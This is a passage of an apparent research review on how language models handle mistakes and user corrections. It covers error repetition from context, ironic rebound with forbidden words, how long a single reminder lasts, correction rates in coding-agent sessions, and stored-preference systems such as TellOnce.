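| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 83 | 90 | 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 | 80 | 90 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 | 90 | 94 | 47 |

According to the paper's summary, more than 75% of wrong choices repeat a mistake from the context, but this holds for every model only after ten repetitions, more than most users would tolerate. After two repetitions, the share ranges from 45% to 87% across models, still well above chance. A single user suggestion had almost no such effect on Gemma2-2B (35%) but a very strong one on Qwen2.5-3B.

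The models also copied good answers. When Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions 50 times each, it gave an average of 49 different answers. After a conversation that contained one of its own answers five times, it gave an average of 8. Repeating mistakes therefore seems to be part of a general tendency to repeat what is in the context. Being able to answer a question correctly did little to prevent this, because a model's accuracy without the mistake in the context was only weakly related to its accuracy with the mistake there.

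These results partly conflict with the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and still did worse. But the tasks differ. In the running-total task, the words and their numbers were always available, so a model could work out the sum without looking at its old answers. In the geometry task, the old answer was to the same question, so a model may treat it as evidence. Nam and colleagues also limited the length of Gemini's reasoning.

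The user never said that the answer was wrong in any of these conversations, so the experiments show what happens when a mistake goes uncorrected. A complaint might have removed much of the effect. The researchers reduced the effect by training models on questions with such mistakes in the context, but the trained models didn't reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

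### Naming the forbidden word

A user who writes "don't say Paris" puts the word "Paris" into the model's context. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one, which psychologists call ironic rebound. If models had the same problem, it would be better to correct them without naming the error.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each had one natural one-word answer. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that word, then told it not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

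| Chance of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

The ban worked on average. The word had an average probability of about 49% across all the prompts without the ban, and appeared in about 23% of answers with it. These averages depend on the mix of prompts, which Rana chose to cover the whole range from unlikely words to near-certain ones, so they don't show how often bans fail in ordinary use.

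To study the failures, Rana took the model's most likely answer to each prompt. It contained the forbidden word in 624 of the 2,500 cases. In 27.2% of these failures, the ban had raised the word's probability. In another 39.9%, it had lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to keep the word out. In the remaining 32.9%, it had made little difference.

The first of these figures should be compared with a base rate, because a ban can raise a word's probability without making it the top answer, as happened in 12.8% of the successes. Across successes and failures together, the ban raised the word's probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%. The model gave the forbidden word in 41% of those cases, compared with 22% of the others. Naming a word is therefore a risk, but it explains only a minority of the failures.

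The effect also depends on how likely the word already was. When its probability was at least 80%, the ban lowered it by 56 percentage points on average. When it was below 20%, the average hardly changed, because large increases in 62 failures cancelled small decreases in 942 successes. A user who corrects an error has usually just seen it, which suggests that the error was fairly likely. A correction that names the error should therefore help more often than it harms, although the error may remain common.

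Rana also examined the model's 28 layers, which process the text one after another. With the ban in place, successes and failures looked much alike until the last six layers, where the feed-forward networks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately) pushed the output more strongly towards the forbidden word in the failures. The model gave more attention weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance does not explain why it ignored the ban.

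These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the original code. They cover only one fairly small model and one-word answers. Longer answers give a model more chances to use a forbidden word, but also more ways to avoid it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave each model a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of that word. In most of the models, the word was much more probable shortly after the instruction than after the longest texts, which they interpret as ironic rebound. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

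This comparison can't show that the ban backfired, because any word that has just appeared in a text may be more likely to appear again soon, whether the text says "do not mention sheep" or "sheep are farm animals". The researchers compared the ban with the same ban at a greater distance. To isolate the effect of forbidding the word, they would have needed to compare it with a sentence that mentions the word without forbidding it. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the effect also fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the added texts. The researchers did not let the models write anything, so it is unknown how often the forbidden word would have appeared.

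In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 27% of the attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier words) made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely, as measured by switching off the heads one at a time. The same words in the context can therefore both raise and lower the forbidden word's probability inside one model.

### How long a single correction lasts

Users who correct an assistant want the correction to last for the rest of the conversation. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested something similar with Qwen3-8B, without reasoning. The model processed a long series of records and had to number each answer, which only required adding one to the previous number.

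In one experiment, Serval changed a number in the model's earlier answer, somewhere after step 100, so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues' measure would have scored those later steps as correct, since each one added the right amount. An error in the context can therefore do harm both by making new errors more likely and by being carried forward through steps that are otherwise correct. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

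A second experiment compared constant reminders with a single one. Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every message, which often made the model lose count. He then tested several additions to this text over 200 steps, with 20 runs of each.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
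| One reminder, just after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| A reminder before every message | 0 | 0% |

Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, five never returned to the right number, and one returned to it only briefly. Four recovered but later went wrong again, and four stayed right until the end, though one of these had only about 20 steps left. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge whether the reminder helped. A single correction seems to have helped, but unreliably. The irrelevant text continued after the reminder, so some of the relapses may have been new disruptions that would have affected any correct count.

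Repeating instructions can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the general rules of the task before every step, all eight runs made an error within 25 steps in recognising records that had appeared before. Without the repeated rules, no run made that error so early. The reminder that worked was short and gave the exact number the model needed. Serval had that number in advance, but a user who had to supply the right answer at every step would gain little from using an assistant.

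### Corrections in real programming work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of programmers' sessions with coding agents. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 public software projects. The programmers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they kept.

A language model sorted the prompts into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and everything else. In sessions with Claude Code, the agent that supplied most of the data, the first three categories made up 45.7% of turns. Users also interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns, so they objected in about half of all turns. At this rate, an average session of about 13 prompts would contain six or seven objections. The agent stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

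Many sessions that contained complaints must still have ended reasonably well, because 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success on another automatic rating. Some of the corrections were probably small, since the most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and corrects the details. But users also discarded much of the code the agents wrote. They deleted about 30% of it, and only 59.4% ended up in the version they saved.

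The records show that corrections are common, so programmers would presumably have noticed by now if a complaint usually made the next answer worse. But the records can't show whether corrections made errors rarer. That would require checking whether each fault came back after the complaint, and comparing it with similar faults that nobody mentioned. The programmers had also chosen to make their sessions public, so they may be more enthusiastic or more demanding than others.

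### Storing a correction for later tasks

A correction normally disappears from the context when the conversation ends, so the user has to repeat it in the next one. Several programs therefore store what users have said and add it to later conversations. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, first tested how well this works. From 32 very long transcripts of work with coding agents, they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether the agent followed a preference, such as removing temporary files, that a user had expressed as a correction. They then ran six models, supplying the old corrections in different ways.

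| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Having the rules in the context helped, so on average these results show no sign that reminding a model of its old errors makes it repeat them. But agents given every rule still broke 45% of the preferences. Zhou and colleagues report that agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no difference, which suggests that the number of rules wasn't the main problem.

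The program TellOnce turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope. A request for a vegan recipe, for example, might reflect a lasting preference or concern a single dinner guest. The program ignores requests that apply only to the current task and compares lasting ones with the rules it already has. Where possible, it also prepares a check, which can be a few lines of code or a question for a language model. In later tasks, the agent receives the rules that apply. If a check finds a violation, TellOnce blocks the action or prompts the agent to revise its work. The model's parameters don't change, and a rule affects only the user who gave the correction, whereas retraining on complaints affects everyone.

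Zhou and colleagues then let simulated users correct agents during one set of tasks, and measured violations on new tasks where the users gave no further corrections. ClawArena and MemoryArena are collections of tasks for agents, and PGMem is a competing memory system.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
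| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, although its lead over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena is within the variation between simulated users. The agents performed the tasks about as well as before.

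Much of the gain may come from the checks. If an agent breaks a rule and then repairs its work because a check failed, the user sees no violation, but the agent's first attempts are no better. That may be good enough for the user. To learn whether the stored correction itself changes behaviour, the researchers would have to count violations before any check runs.

### Correcting early, correcting late and starting again

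It is reasonable to infer that correcting a mistake early in a conversation works better than correcting it later, but neither Nam and colleagues nor Serval tested this directly. In Nam and colleagues' tests of three small models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one uncorrected mistake and by 24–62% after five, so an early correction should prevent some of the decline. But nobody corrected the mistakes in that experiment, so it doesn't compare a correction after one mistake with the same correction after five. Serval always gave his single reminder right after the first error and didn't try a later one.

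An early correction may also have a disadvantage, because it moves further back in the text as the conversation continues. Serval's results suggest that it may be worth repeating the correction just before the next step where it matters. He tested only a single reminder and a reminder at every step, so the best interval between reminders is unknown.

Many users give up on corrections and open a new conversation. Nam and colleagues begin their paper with an anecdote in which an assistant keeps proposing the same failed fix for a bug and then solves the problem in a fresh session, though the second attempt might have succeeded by chance. Their experiments offer some support for restarting. The condition without mistakes is in effect a restart, and the same models answered the same questions more accurately in it. Sinha and colleagues' results with error-free histories are consistent with this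 for models that don't reason first.

Sinha and colleagues also tested a partial restart, keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context. Performance improved significantly as they kept fewer turns. This worked because each step of the running total depends only on the previous total and the next word. In most real work, though, earlier turns contain decisions that the user wants to keep. A programmer who restarts has to explain the project again, and if the code carried over still contains the bug, so does the new conversation.

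Asking the model to check its earlier answers is less drastic but had mixed results in the same experiments. It helped Gemma3 models at first, until the extra text filled their context and accuracy collapsed. It did almost nothing for Qwen3 models with reasoning, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Other common advice is about how to word a correction. Rana suggests describing what the answer should contain, or forbidding a whole category instead of one word, but he didn't test either. His results give some reason to expect a benefit when naming the forbidden word would raise its probability, but none in the more common failures, where the ban isn't strong enough.

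None of these experiments compared correcting an assistant in place with restarting and including the correction in the new request. This comparison would need three groups of conversations that begin with the same error. The user would correct the assistant and continue in the first group, restart with the correction included in the second, and restart with only the original request in the third. Comparing the last two groups would measure the correction's effect, and comparing the first two would measure how much the old error in the context reduces that effect. With the invented numbers for month-first dates, the error rates would be 35%, 17% and 60%. If the real rates were similar, the correction would be worth giving in either place, and restarting would be worthwhile whenever the user could easily supply the rest of the context again.
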